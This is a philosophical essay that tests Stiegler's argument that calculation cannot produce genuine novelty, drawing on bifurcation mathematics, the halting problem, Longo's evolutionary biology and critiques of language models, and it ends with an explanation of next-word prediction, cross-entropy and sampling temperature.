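Stiegler thought that Chris Anderson, the editor in chief of *Wired*, had announced the triumph of the understanding over reason in his article *The End of Theory* (2008). Anderson argued that huge amounts of data were making the scientific method obsolete. Scientists had always built models, tested them and distrusted mere correlations, but now, he wrote, "Correlation is enough."

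Anderson's examples came mostly from Google, which ranked web pages by counting links, without determining why one page was better than another. In science, he pointed to Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and air and discovered thousands of unknown species of bacteria and other life-forms. Venter could say almost nothing about how these species looked or lived, because he had only stretches of DNA that matched nothing in the database.

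Both examples contain more theory than Anderson acknowledged. Counting links works only if people tend to link to good pages, which is a hypothesis about people. An unmatched stretch of DNA points to a new species only if biologists already know roughly how much DNA varies within and between species. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy replied three days after Anderson's article with *The End of Theory?* (2008), which called the article a new low point for *Wired*.

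Stiegler took Anderson more seriously. He read the article as a symptom of proletarianization reaching theoretical knowledge, though he did not think theory was finished. He told Rouvroy that in Anderson's world the understanding had become self-sufficient, so nobody needed reason or debate any more.

In a lecture at Durham University, Stiegler (2015) said that Anderson had made a "serious mistake", because knowledge is an open system, and an open system that closes eventually disappears. Google's translation program, one of Anderson's own examples, learned from texts that human translators had written. If all translators stopped working and nothing replaced their texts, the program would keep repeating the usage of their final year.

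That is a good objection to Anderson, but Anderson's article is weak evidence that scientists were giving up theory, especially as CITP rejected it within days. Stiegler also cited Alan Greenspan, whom he described as the first person to rise against Anderson, four months after the article. This is an odd description, since Greenspan was explaining a financial crisis to Congress. By Stiegler's account, Greenspan admitted that the models had used only twenty years of data. Stiegler concluded that economic life always contains something improbable that calls for reason, but a statistician might conclude instead that the models needed data from decades with worse economic conditions.

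### Who can certify a new category?

Stiegler writes that interpretation "cannot be delegated" to an automatic system. In his view, records allow several readings but do not determine which one is right. A hospital's files on a cluster of patients might fit a rare form of flu and a new disease equally well. Someone has to decide between the two explanations and convince other doctors.

Stiegler distinguishes two ways in which a community certifies what it knows. In analytic certification, people check a case against categories they already accept, as when a laboratory compares a blood sugar reading with the threshold for diabetes. Software that checks a mathematical proof line by line does something similar. He accepts that machines can sometimes do this work.

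In synthetic certification, people accept a new category, as doctors did when they agreed that diabetes was more than one disease. Stiegler says people can never delegate this to a system, because it is a process of interpretation.

Stiegler's reason is weaker than it sounds, because he defines choosing between interpretations as "disautomatizing", which rules out automatic systems by definition, whatever they produce. Clustering software can already sort patients into groups that no doctor has named. Stiegler could reply that such a group becomes a disease only when doctors adopt it. That seems right, but it would show only that machines cannot adopt the category on the doctors' behalf. They might still invent it.

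The claim makes more sense if it is about authority. Even an opinion poll that predicted an election perfectly would not elect anyone, because people vote to decide how they will live, not to guess the result. Stiegler made a similar point about the law when he told Rouvroy that a judge knows the world is unjust, and that the law is a promise about how people want it to be. Even a complete record of the facts cannot replace that promise.

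People can still lose authority over decisions that are formally theirs. Rouvroy described software that advises judges on whether to release a prisoner early. The judge is free to ignore the advice, but if she releases a prisoner against it and he commits another crime, she will take the blame personally. Over time, the software's advice may in practice become the decision. This danger supports the social claim in step 6 but not steps 4 and 5, because a machine could produce a new idea and people could still decide what to do with it.

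### A new job for calculation

Stiegler did not want to ban any of this technology. He used digital tools for his dissertation and later helped develop software with the French National Library for people who interpret texts. "To be able to interpret, one needs to calculate," he told Rouvroy. In his 2019 lecture, he said that calculation calls for "neither a rejection nor a condemnation, but a refunctionalization", which means giving it a new function.

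The new job is to help people break out of their routines. As he had said in Shanghai, this would require data structures that serve deliberation. He did not describe one in detail, but film ratings may illustrate what he had in mind. Suppose that five critics give a film one star and five give it five stars, while all ten give another film three. Both films average three stars, so a site that stores only the average loses the critics' disagreement about the first film. If the site kept each rating with the critic's reasons, software could find such disagreements faster than readers can and direct readers to them.

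This matches what Stiegler says about records in general. Written records make conflicts of interpretation public, and he thinks these conflicts set off new interpretations. So the averaging causes the damage here, and a different calculation could undo it.

Stiegler saw money as the obstacle, complaining that the platforms' business models determine their calculations. A company that earns money from every play has a good reason to suggest song A, which most people will accept, and little reason to risk fifty plays on song C.

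### Plaine Commune

Stiegler and his colleagues planned the Plaine Commune programme as a ten-year experiment in a different economy, based on the conditional income that Stiegler proposed for "neganthropic" projects. Their model was the French scheme that provides performing artists and film workers with unemployment benefits between jobs. Stiegler liked it because it recognized that actors are also working when they rehearse or learn between contracts.

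The project brought families, businesses and community groups together with academics to work on local problems. Its most visible result, according to Moore, was a clinic run by the child psychiatrist Marie-Claude Bossière, which aimed to limit the harm that too much screen time does to young children. Participants realized that parents often handed over a tablet because they were exhausted, and set up a local babysitting network.

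Stiegler privately called the experiment a failure. People blamed a lack of money, politicians who had to think about the next election, and a shortage of suitable projects. Moore suggests that the idea itself may not have been worked out well enough.

The babysitting network is a modest success. It is also very Stieglerian in one way, because a group of people started with a question about screens and arrived at a better one about tired parents. But the network needed no new data structure, so we learn little from it about whether algorithms can be made to serve deliberation, which was the more ambitious part of the plan.

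### Moore on Stiegler's certainty

Moore, who worked with Stiegler on *Bifurcate*, is sympathetic but critical. He reports that after the book came out, Stiegler told a confidante that it was the best book he had ever read. Other colleagues also had worries about the late work. David-François Sebbah hears an "almost oracular tone" in it, and Jean-Hugues Barthélémy complains that Stiegler kept inventing words, such as "neganthropy", without developing them into proper concepts. Moore largely accepts the charge of dogmatic certainty.

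Moore attributes Stiegler's certainty to exhaustion. He draws on the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who wrote about alcoholics whose drinking has become so much a part of them that giving it up would mean becoming someone else. People under too much strain can cling to their beliefs in the same way. Moore also cites the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who called fatigue the opposite of reason because a tired mind falls back on repetition. On this reading, Stiegler's certainty was a defence, and his own theory of exhausted minds helps to explain it.

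This may well be true of Stiegler, but he could have been tired and still been right. The point is stronger as an addition to his theory. He hoped that taking part in research would restore people's trust in one another, but if people cling to certainties because they are worn out, they may need rest and security before they can take part.

Moore also mentions the psychopharmacologist Robin Carhart-Harris's hypothesis that psychedelic drugs can help patients by introducing some entropy into minds that have become too rigid. Moore asks what this would mean for Stiegler, who nearly always treated entropy as something to fight. Another of the colleagues, Pieter Lemmens, wonders what such drugs might have done for Stiegler's own thinking.

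## What is a bifurcation, and can it be calculated?

Stiegler wanted software to help people break out of their routines, and he called this "bifurcation". The word comes from mathematics, where it means a qualitative change in a system's behaviour that occurs when some quantity passes a threshold. Mathematicians routinely calculate such thresholds. Step 4 of the argument, that bifurcations exceed calculation, is therefore false in the mathematical sense of the word, so Stiegler must mean something else by it.

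### The logistic map

The usual first example is the logistic map, which the ecologist Robert May made famous in 1976 as a simple model of animal populations:

x → r x(1 − x)

Here x is this year's population as a share of the largest the habitat could hold, r reflects how fast the animals breed, and the formula gives next year's x. If r is 2.8, the population settles at about 0.64, but if r is 3.2, it ends up alternating from year to year between about 0.80 and 0.51.

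The switch happens at exactly r = 3. A steady population must satisfy x = r x(1 − x), which gives x = 1 − 1/r. If the population is slightly off that value, the formula multiplies the error by about 2 − r every year, and this factor reaches −1 when r is 3. At r = 2.8 the factor is −0.8, so the error changes sign each year and shrinks, while at r = 3.2 it is −1.2, so the error grows until the population settles into the two-year cycle. By similar algebra, a four-year cycle replaces the two-year one at r = 1 + √6, or about 3.45.

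Above about 3.57, many values of r produce no cycle at all. When r is 4, a small error doubles every year on average, so an ecologist who measures the population to one part in a million has a useless forecast after about twenty years. Longo (2012), in *Incomputability in Physics and Biology*, traces the understanding of this kind of randomness to Henri Poincaré's 1890 work on three bodies that attract one another by gravity. The bodies follow exact laws, but nobody can measure exactly where they start. A computer that runs the logistic map from a stored number, however, prints the same sequence every time. The unpredictability arises when the law is applied to measurements, and it limits people and machines equally.

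### Changing the rules

Stiegler came closer to the mathematical sense when he drew on the French economist René Passet, who described how a system starts to work differently when it reaches a limit, such as the rate at which a resource can renew itself. Suppose a village lives off a stock of N tonnes of fish, which grows by 0.5N(1 − N/1000) tonnes a year. Growth peaks at 125 tonnes a year, when the stock is 500 tonnes. If the boats take 120 tonnes a year, the stock can hold steady at 600. If they take 130, the catch exceeds the growth whatever the size of the stock, and the fish run out. The bifurcation is at a catch of 125 tonnes a year, which a fisheries biologist can calculate from the growth formula.

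In his 2016 lectures in Nanjing, Stiegler called such a passage "a sudden return to entropy". He used "bifurcation" for what people might do about it. The villagers would bifurcate, in his sense, if they invented a new way of sharing the catch. He described this as a power to change the rules. He also said that thought has infinite speed, by which he seems to have meant that it can leave an established circuit however fast things move along it. People can't change the laws of physics, he added, but they can use them locally in new ways, and he mentioned the scanning tunnelling microscope, which makes single atoms visible.

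He called the power "quasi-causal", a term from Gilles Deleuze, who had adapted it from the ancient Stoics. Roughly, a person is the quasi-cause of an event if she did not cause it but makes it the start of something of her own. Deleuze's example in *The Logic of Sense* (1969) was Joë Bousquet, a French poet who was paralysed by a bullet in the First World War and built his life's writing around the wound. In the same way, the villagers did not want the fish to run out, but they can make the shortage the reason for a better institution. This partly explains how people make use of an accident, but not how they come up with the poem or the institution, or why a machine could not.

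Stiegler's other source was *The Function of Reason* (1929) by Alfred North Whitehead, who saw two tendencies in history, a slow decay of physical nature and an upward course in which life renews itself. Whitehead called reason the "organ of emphasis upon novelty". Stürmer (2026), in *The Function of Unreason*, takes that phrase literally. Whitehead thought that new things happen all the time without help from reason, and that reason picks out some of them and uses them to live better. Stürmer also warns that Whitehead used "bifurcation" in a different sense, as a technical term for splitting nature into the world that physicists describe and the world that people perceive, which he objected to.

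If Whitehead is right, step 3 needs rewording, because noesis would select new things without having to produce them. An accident or a program could supply the new thing, and the thinking would lie in seeing what it was good for. Stiegler wanted more than selection. According to Stürmer, he believed that automated systems now shut out novelty in advance, so people can no longer rely on it to appear and have to create the conditions for it.

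Longo gives a reason to doubt that a program could do the selecting too. In *Interview with Giuseppe Longo*, he tells Bartolini that he and Cristian Calude showed that any large enough database must contain correlations of a given kind, even if the numbers in it are random. For example, however you colour the numbers from 1 to 9 red or blue, there will always be three evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. With eight numbers you can avoid this (two red, two blue, two red, two blue). Since nine numbers are enough to guarantee the pattern, finding it among them gives you no information about how they were coloured.

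Somebody therefore has to decide which patterns mean something, though part of that decision is routine. A program can check whether a pattern recurs in new data, which rules out most of the accidental ones. But it can't determine which of the rest are worth attention unless someone has told it what to value.

### Rare outcomes

Stiegler's favourite word for what thought produces is "improbable", which suggests rarity, but rarity alone does not put something beyond calculation. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so a well-shuffled pack is almost certainly in an order that no pack has been in before. A computer can instantly produce such an order and calculate its exact probability.

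Most possible proteins will never exist, and the ones that do exist depend on history. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) illustrate this in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* with proteins that are 200 amino acids long. With 20 kinds of amino acid, there are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, such proteins. Longo and colleagues say that the universe could not make them all in 10³⁹ times its present age, even if all its 10⁸⁰ particles did nothing else and worked at the shortest time scale in physics. Their figure looks far too low, which strengthens their point. If each particle made one protein in each of these shortest intervals, the job would take about 10¹¹⁹ times the age of the universe.

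Even so, a few lines of code can describe the whole set, because it consists of every string of 200 letters from an alphabet of 20. Longo and colleagues accept that possibilities don't count as new just because most of them are never explored. They give the example of glass, which settles into one of many arrangements and never explores the rest. Physicists can still describe all those arrangements in advance.

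### The halting problem

Some questions cannot be answered by any computer, however fast. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input.

Suppose that a program H can always correctly determine whether a given program will stop on a given input. Another program, D, could then take the text of any program and use H to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs. H is wrong about D, so no program can always get this right.

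Nobody has shown that people can do what H would have to do, so results like this don't prove that minds surpass machines. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and a short program can look for an exception and stop if it finds one. Anyone with a general method for the halting problem could settle the conjecture by determining whether that program ever stops. Mathematicians have no such method and, like programs, solve some cases and fail at others.

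Longo (2019), in *Information at the Threshold of Interpretation*, argues that Turing's result and Kurt Gödel's related theorem limit the manipulation of signs by rules, but not thought. He points out that mathematicians have proved statements about whole numbers that the standard axioms of arithmetic cannot settle, such as a version of Joseph Kruskal's theorem about trees (branching diagrams). However, mathematicians prove such statements by adopting stronger assumptions, which a computer can also use. In 2013, Christian Sternagel used the proof assistant Isabelle to check a proof of Kruskal's theorem. People and machines can both go beyond a particular set of axioms, but nobody has shown that people can go beyond all of them.

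Longo also asks how a computer that follows rules could invent the formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers. By legend, Carl Friedrich Gauss found it at the age of seven by writing the numbers out twice, the second time in reverse, and adding up the columns. A program can find it in a more routine way. It computes the first few sums, which are 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. The gaps between them are 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each gap is 1 larger than the one before, which suggests that the formula is quadratic. The program fits a quadratic to the first three sums, gets n(n + 1)/2, and can then prove it by induction. A person did have to think of looking at the gaps, as Longo could object, but she thought of a general method, and the program used it to find a formula that she might not have known.

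Stiegler's better examples are inventions of new kinds of object. Euclid's line, for example, has length but no thickness, and nobody found it by searching a list of possible lines.

### Possibilities that nobody has listed

Suppose the village council is considering three measures: fewer boats, a closed season and nets with wider holes. A program can estimate how each would affect the fish stock. Then a member suggests that all the boats pool their catch and split the money, so that nobody gains by racing to sea. The program had assigned this idea no probability, not even zero, because it was not one of the three measures. Stürmer mentions that Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist who influenced Stiegler, was troubled by a related gap in probability theory, where an event with zero probability may or may not be impossible. (A number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability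 of being exactly one half, although one half is a possible result.)

Step 4 requires a bifurcation that adds to the list of possibilities, because only that kind is incalculable in Stiegler's sense. A rare protein does not qualify, because it is already on a list of possible proteins. Nor does the halting problem, which is as hard for people as for programs.

A program that printed every string of letters as long as the council member's suggestion to pool the catch would print her suggestion too, so someone could argue that it was on a list after all. But the program would also print an astronomical amount of nonsense, and nothing would mark her suggestion as a good idea, so the program would need a test for good ideas to find it.

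Some fields have such a test. For example, a program can check whether a formal proof follows the rules. So a program that checked every possible string would eventually print every theorem that follows from a given set of axioms, including those nobody has thought of yet. It would take absurdly long, but no proof within those axioms is incalculable in principle. Stiegler's claim is more plausible where people change the test itself, as when they accepted Euclid's line, or when a council that used to care about tonnes of fish begins to care about fairness.

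Philosophers still argue over the term. The programme for a 2025 conference on bifurcation at Leuphana University in Lüneburg included a talk by Donovan Stewart called "There is No 'The Incalculable'".

### The swim bladder

Longo, Montévil and the American biologist Stuart Kauffman offer the best scientific support for the idea that possibilities can be new. To predict the path of a planet, a physicist first defines its phase space, the set of all states it could be in, which includes every combination of position and momentum. A law then determines the planet's path through that space. Longo and colleagues argue that biologists can never predict evolution this way, because evolution keeps changing the space.

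Their best-known example is the swim bladder, a sac that many fish use to stay at one depth without effort. Palaeontologists think it developed from the lungs of early fish. In Longo and colleagues' account, water got into some of those lungs and left a sac containing both air and water, which happened to affect how the fish floated. Natural selection could then improve the sac as a float.

A lung has countless side effects, such as adding weight, making a faint noise and taking up space. To list its possible functions in advance, a biologist would have had to guess which of these effects might one day help some fish in some environment. Longo and colleagues argue that such a list has no end and no natural order, so no algorithm can produce it. Biologists can say that floating was one of the functions that mattered only after selection has acted.

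The swim bladder then made it possible for a worm or a bacterium to evolve to live inside it. Selection had favoured the bladder because it helped fish float, and the new habitat was a by-product. Longo and colleagues say that the bladder enables this evolution but does not cause it.

They conclude that "no law entails the evolution of the biosphere". Nobody can write the equations without a list of functions, or solve them without a list of the places where organisms might live. They accept that physics can explain how an existing heart pumps blood, and that evolution is not pure chance, since octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved very similar eyes. This last point weakens their case a little, because a biologist who knew only about light and cells might well have guessed that something would evolve an eye. Some functions are therefore easier to foresee than others.

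### Is the swim bladder really new?

A physicist could object that every arrangement of atoms in a swim bladder was possible before fish existed. Longo and colleagues reply that the new function belongs to the space of organisms and their traits, not to the phase space of physics. That seems fair, because nobody can do biology with a list of atoms. But their reply makes newness depend on how we describe things, and by that standard computers produce new possibilities too.

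In the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, a computer updates a grid of squares by two rules. A live square stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. Neither rule involves movement, but Conway's group noticed that one pattern of five live squares, which they called a glider, moves diagonally across the grid by one square every four steps. Other people later found patterns that fire streams of gliders, and used the streams as signals to build working computers inside the game.

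Every pattern in the game was possible from the start, just as every arrangement of atoms was. If flotation was a new function of an old lung, then carrying a signal was a new function of a glider's five squares. Longo and colleagues could answer that gliders carry signals only for the people who use them, while the swim bladder does something for the fish. This difference is real, but it concerns who benefits and does not show that calculation could never have produced the new function.

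According to the references in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), Longo and colleagues published their paper in the proceedings of a conference on genetic and evolutionary computation. That field has an example similar to the swim bladder. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described using an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. The program connected real transistors in different ways, tested the results and bred from the best. Some of the successful circuits were radio receivers rather than oscillators. They picked up waves from nearby computers, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, a function nobody had listed for those tracks.

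The swim bladder also shows that step 4 is ambiguous. Saying that a turn "exceeds calculation" may mean that nobody could have calculated beforehand that it would happen, or that nothing that works by calculating could bring it about. Longo and colleagues argue for the first claim. Stiegler needs the second to get to step 5, and the example doesn't support it, because mutation and selection produced the swim bladder without any noesis.

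### Computers as constraints

Montévil has done the most to apply this biology to computers. In *Understanding Living Beings by Analogy with Computers*, Montévil (2021) calls both bones and software constraints, structures that stay the same for a while and channel what happens around them. The bones of an arm prevent many movements but make most of its useful ones possible. Software likewise limits and enables what its users can do. Some constraints mainly help new ones to appear. For example, the comments that programmers leave in their code don't affect how the program runs, but they make it easier for the next programmer to change it.

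In Montévil's view, traditional computer science describes a special case, in which a machine runs a fixed program on a fixed input on its own. He compares this to classical mechanics, which works for small masses and speeds but is a limiting case of general relativity. Computers in use rarely run this way, because people keep giving them new inputs and rewriting their programs.

Montévil and his colleague Matteo Mossio had already introduced a symbol in biology, χ, for the part of an organism that no fixed rule covers. It refers to an actual thing with a past, not to a quantity. Biologists do something similar when they tie a species' name to one preserved specimen. Montévil suggests using a similar symbol for the people who use computers, so that computer scientists would define a user by her history, as a doctor does with a patient. He admits that he has not worked this out yet. The idea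 follows Stiegler, who wanted to build "incalculable fields" into computing so that people would have something to deliberate about. For example, a town's software for housing applications might leave one part of the form unscored and pause until a panel had read and discussed it.

This view of computers is sensible, but it conflicts with the assumption in step 5 that a computer only calculates. If Montévil is right, that is true only of an isolated computer. A computer with users, sensors and a connection to the world also has a history, and Bird and Layzell's program produced its radio because it was working with real circuits.

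Longo is more dismissive of the machines themselves. He told Bartolini that digital computers are perhaps a little boring, because they repeat themselves identically. A simulated hurricane is the same each time it starts from the same numbers, but no real hurricane happens twice. He rates neural networks more highly than older AI, but calls them "remote shadows" of an animal brain, which is always active and belongs to a body with a history.

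Even if this is true, a repeatable result can still be original. If a program prints a new proof on Monday and prints it again on Tuesday, the proof was still new on Monday. Adding random numbers from a physical source would make the machine's results unrepeatable but not necessarily original, since they might just be noise. Longo also expects people to invent "yet another machine" some day, so his criticism is aimed at present-day computers, and Stiegler cannot use it against every future machine.

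### From organisms to thought

Even if Longo and his colleagues are right about evolution, Stiegler still has to show that their argument applies to ideas as well as organisms. Both scientists he relied on admit that the two are far apart. In his 2019 essay, Longo derives meaning from movement. He argues that an amoeba that bumps into something can take the bump as good or bad because it was already heading somewhere. But he says there is a "huge distance" between this and human knowledge. Montévil states that noesis is not a biological concept.

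Inventions also develop differently from species. Stürmer explains that Georgescu-Roegen thought tools evolve the way the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck imagined animals did, with each generation inheriting traits the last one acquired. Unlike mutations, changes to tools are usually deliberate.

Still, old tools do acquire new functions. According to the usual story, the microwave oven came about after a snack melted in the pocket of the American engineer Percy Spencer while he was standing near a magnetron, the tube that generates the waves for radar. Nobody would have listed cooking among the functions of radar equipment. So the history of technology seems as hard to predict as the evolution of fish.

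A shorter argument reaches this conclusion without biology. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. Popper applied this to both human scientists and calculating machines. His argument supports Stiegler's view that the future is open, but it gives no reason to think that only people can create what is new in it.

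### Indeterminacy inside the machine

Stiegler thought that calculation was closed and that anything new had to come from outside it. Two philosophers of computing, Luciana Parisi and M. Beatrice Fazi, disagree. In *Contagious Architecture* (2013), Parisi draws on a number that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin named Omega, which is the probability that a program written by tossing a coin for each bit will eventually stop. Each n-bit program that stops adds 1/2ⁿ to Omega. If a toy language had only two programs that stop, one of two bits and the other of three, its Omega would be 1/4 + 1/8, or 0.375. The Omega of a real programming language also has an exact value, but no program can compute more than a limited number of its digits, because knowing them all would solve the halting problem. Parisi infers that the incomputable is already part of computation and does not have to come from living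 users.

Fazi makes a related argument in *Contingent Computation* (2018), where she writes that "indeterminacy dwells at the logical heart of computation". Stürmer quotes this line with approval. He contrasts it with a remark by the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, who wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate any thing".

Parisi and Fazi are right that a process can follow rules without being foreseeable. Someone may know every line of a program and still have no quicker way to learn what it will do than to run it. This removes one of Stiegler's reasons for thinking that calculation can only return what people have already put into it. But Omega is a poor model of a new idea, because each step of a given program is fully determined and the program never produces the digits it cannot compute. The halting problem supports neither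 the claim that machines can be creative nor the claim that humans are superior to them.

### Hui on machines that use surprises

Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong who wrote his doctorate under Stiegler, thinks that critics of AI often attack an outdated kind of machine. In *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019), he argues that modern machines are recursive, meaning they take their own results as input and adjust to them. For example, when a fraudster invents a new trick, a spam filter lets the message through, users mark it as spam, and the filter improves by changing its settings. If machines can use unexpected events to improve, then such events do not mark the limit of what machines can do.

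Stiegler could reply that the filter has only got better at a job that somebody gave it. It still sorts mail, and that job doesn't include considering whether people might be happier with less of it. This is a reasonable answer, but Stiegler would be conceding a good deal. He would no longer be claiming that machines cannot deal with the improbable, only that they cannot change their own purposes.

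Hui believes there is a limit to calculation, and looks for it in experiences that people cannot turn into a procedure. In *Art and Cosmotechnics* (2021) he discusses Chinese landscape painting, which he thinks can bring people into contact with something unknown without making it an object of calculation. This claim concerns what art does for the people who make it and look at it, so a machine that failed to do the same could still produce new theorems or medicines.

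Stürmer is also wary of the vocabulary of entropy. He borrows Hui's phrase "thermodynamic ideology" for the belief that humanity is locked in an endless struggle against the entropy of its own society, and applies it to Georgescu-Roegen, who thought an economy could at best waste less. Stürmer thinks Whitehead's idea of reason gave Stiegler a way out of this ideology, because reason for Whitehead aims at living better and not merely at putting off the end.

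### Does a bifurcation need consciousness?

In *Un avenir commun au sein de la société numérique*, a master's thesis that mostly relies on Stiegler, Vanvlasselaer (2025) asks where living things are supposed to get their power to bifurcate. He takes Stiegler's answer to be consciousness, and objects on functionalist grounds. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system work together, whatever the parts are made of. If they are right, it will soon be hard to rule out that language models are conscious, and therefore that they can bifurcate. Vanvlasselaer adds that if bifurcations come from errors, these models already make many. His tentative personal opinion is that Stiegler's argument may hold for classical algorithms but is probably wrong about neural networks.

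Vanvlasselaer makes some of these claims too quickly. He calls functionalism perhaps the most widely accepted theory, but only about a third of philosophers favoured it in a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, though no rival had more support. He also says that only dualists, who separate mind from body, can be sure that machines will never be conscious. Yet according to Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which does not involve a separate mind, ordinary digital computers are not conscious because of the way their circuits are connected. Making errors does not set a machine apart either, since a broken calculator also makes them.

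A neural network on a digital computer is itself an algorithm, so whatever Turing proved about programs applies to it. But programmers write the rules of a classical program, whereas training sets a network's numerical weights, often billions of them, and no programmer chooses their values. This is a good reason to doubt that such a machine is limited to possibilities its makers had listed, whether or not the machine is conscious.

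Stiegler does not make consciousness the source of bifurcations, although his account of memory and expectation starts from Husserl's description of the conscious mind. In the 2016 lectures he says that living things get from automatic selection to real decisions only when their bodily organs combine with tertiary retentions, such as writing, which allow a group to interpret its past in more than one way. On this view, a mind without artefacts could not bifurcate in his sense, however conscious it was. In the same lectures he said that artificial intelligence seems to represent "some kind of a limit", then asked, "But what kind, and to what extent?" He sounded less sure then than he did in Shanghai two years later.

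A functionalist could use this account against Stiegler more effectively than Vanvlasselaer does. If bifurcation depends on an arrangement of memories, expectations and shared records, a machine with the same arrangement should also be able to bifurcate. To answer this objection, Stiegler would have to identify something that people bring to the arrangement and machines do not. The most likely candidate in his lectures is desire. He says that thought bifurcates "at the speed of desire", and he describes knowledge as a way that life takes care of itself. Longo's amoeba also suggests that desire matters, since a bump means something to it only because it was going somewhere. A machine may well want nothing in this sense. But the swim bladder arose without anybody wanting it, so Stiegler would still have to explain why a new idea could not arise the same way.

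## Does a language model produce only what is probable?

According to step 1 of the argument, calculation derives probabilities from recorded traces. A language model looks like the purest case, since developers first train it to predict the next word of existing texts. Two of Stiegler's readers have extended his argument to such models. Anne Alombert, a philosopher at Université Paris 8 who co-wrote the lexicon of *Bifurcate*, argues from how the programs calculate, while Daniel Ross, who has translated a dozen of Stiegler's books into English, starts from how people listen.

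### Alombert on artificial stupidity

Alombert's book on the subject is *De la bêtise artificielle* (2025), or "On Artificial Stupidity". In Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine's *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2026), Alombert explains that by *bêtise* she means a collective loss of meaning, in which bland text and images pile up until they drown whatever is worth reading. She doesn't mean that the machines are stupid, since asking whether an algorithm is stupid or intelligent makes as little sense to her as asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. According to Citéphilo's *La bêtise artificielle* (2025), the notice for a public talk on the book, simulating people's abilities to write, speak and create leads to the proletarianization of those abilities.

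Alombert (2025) gives the reasoning in more detail in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*. A person who writes draws on her own memories and imagines a reader, and no two people have the same memories, so her writing carries something singular. If she asks ChatGPT to write instead, the program computes the most probable sequence of signs for her request, much as a phone completes a text message. Singular expressions are too rare in the data to count, so the program systematically eliminates them. A culture that loses these expressions can no longer renew itself, because every invention begins as a departure from the norm.

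In the 2026 conversation she also compares text prediction to weather forecasting. A forecast does not produce the storm, but people often send the sentence a program predicts. This is the loop of trace and suggestion again. How far the loop changes people's own writing is a separate question from her claim about the program, which is that it reproduces what is common and omits what is rare.

### Predicting the next word

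Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The training texts might, for example, continue "Time is a" with "river" half the time, "thief" 30% of the time and "teacher" 20% of the time. During training, a program compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually came next and computes a penalty of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the model gave that word, so a smaller q means a larger penalty. The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this for trillions of words.

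The average penalty is the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p log₂ q

Here p is how often each word really occurs and q is the model's probability for it. Cross-entropy equals the Shannon entropy of the data plus a gap that is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. If the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its cross-entropy is 1.49 bits. A model that gave the most common word too much probability, with 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, would score 1.58 bits, about as bad as a model that gave all three words the same probability. A model that gave "river" a probability of 1 would receive an infinite penalty the first time "thief" occurred.

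Training by prediction therefore penalizes a model for eliminating rare words, so Alombert's description of the mechanism is wrong on this point. A model that matched its data perfectly would write "teacher" one time in five, and a phrase that follows once in 10,000 times in the data would follow equally often in the output.

The argument is also wrong about averages. In *Pharmacologie de l’ « intelligence artificielle »*, Alombert (2025) says that the statistics behind these systems reinforce averages and amplify biases. But a language model does not average the possible next words. If "river" and "thief" are both possible, it gives each its own probability. These probabilities also depend on all the preceding text, so "estoppel", a rare word in English, is likely in the third line of a limerick about contract law. As evidence of amplification, Alombert cites a UNESCO study of models from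 OpenAI and Meta in which, she reports, at least 30% of the texts presented women as models, waitresses or prostitutes. That is an ugly figure, but it does not show that the models exaggerate unless it is compared with the rate in their data, since a model that matched its data perfectly would repeat a cliché as often as the data do.

Real models do not match their data perfectly. An expression that occurs once in the training texts may leave almost no trace in the weights, and this is the strongest part of Alombert's claim. But the match can be good. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions with how often it was right. The two agreed closely before the later stages of training and much less afterwards. Any narrowing of the output therefore probably has more to do with those later stages, and with how a program picks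 words from the probabilities, than with the initial training.

### Picking a word

The simplest rule is to take the most probable word every time, which is how Alombert describes the process. This can produce a sequence that is not at all typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet the chance of seeing it is about one in 10²². Ordinary sequences have around 60 heads, though each of them is individually less probable than 100 heads. Text behaves in a similar way. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) reported that programs searching for the most probable continuation produced bland, repetitive passages, while human writing regularly used less probable words.

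Chatbots therefore usually draw words at random according to their probabilities, which a setting called temperature adjusts. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, like the squared rule for song suggestions. Two other settings exclude the least probable words. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable words, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable words whose probabilities add up to at least p.

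| Setting | River | Thief | Teacher | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 bits |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1.23 bits |
| Temperature 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.56 bits |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.95 bits |

The effect compounds over a text. At temperature 1, "teacher" is 0.4 times as likely as "river", so a passage with ten choices as unusual as that one is about 1/10,000 as likely as the passage that uses the most likely word each time. At temperature 0.5, it is about 1/100,000,000 as likely. Raising the temperature makes the prose stranger, but at high settings the text soon stops making sense, because many more of the unlikely words are bad than good.

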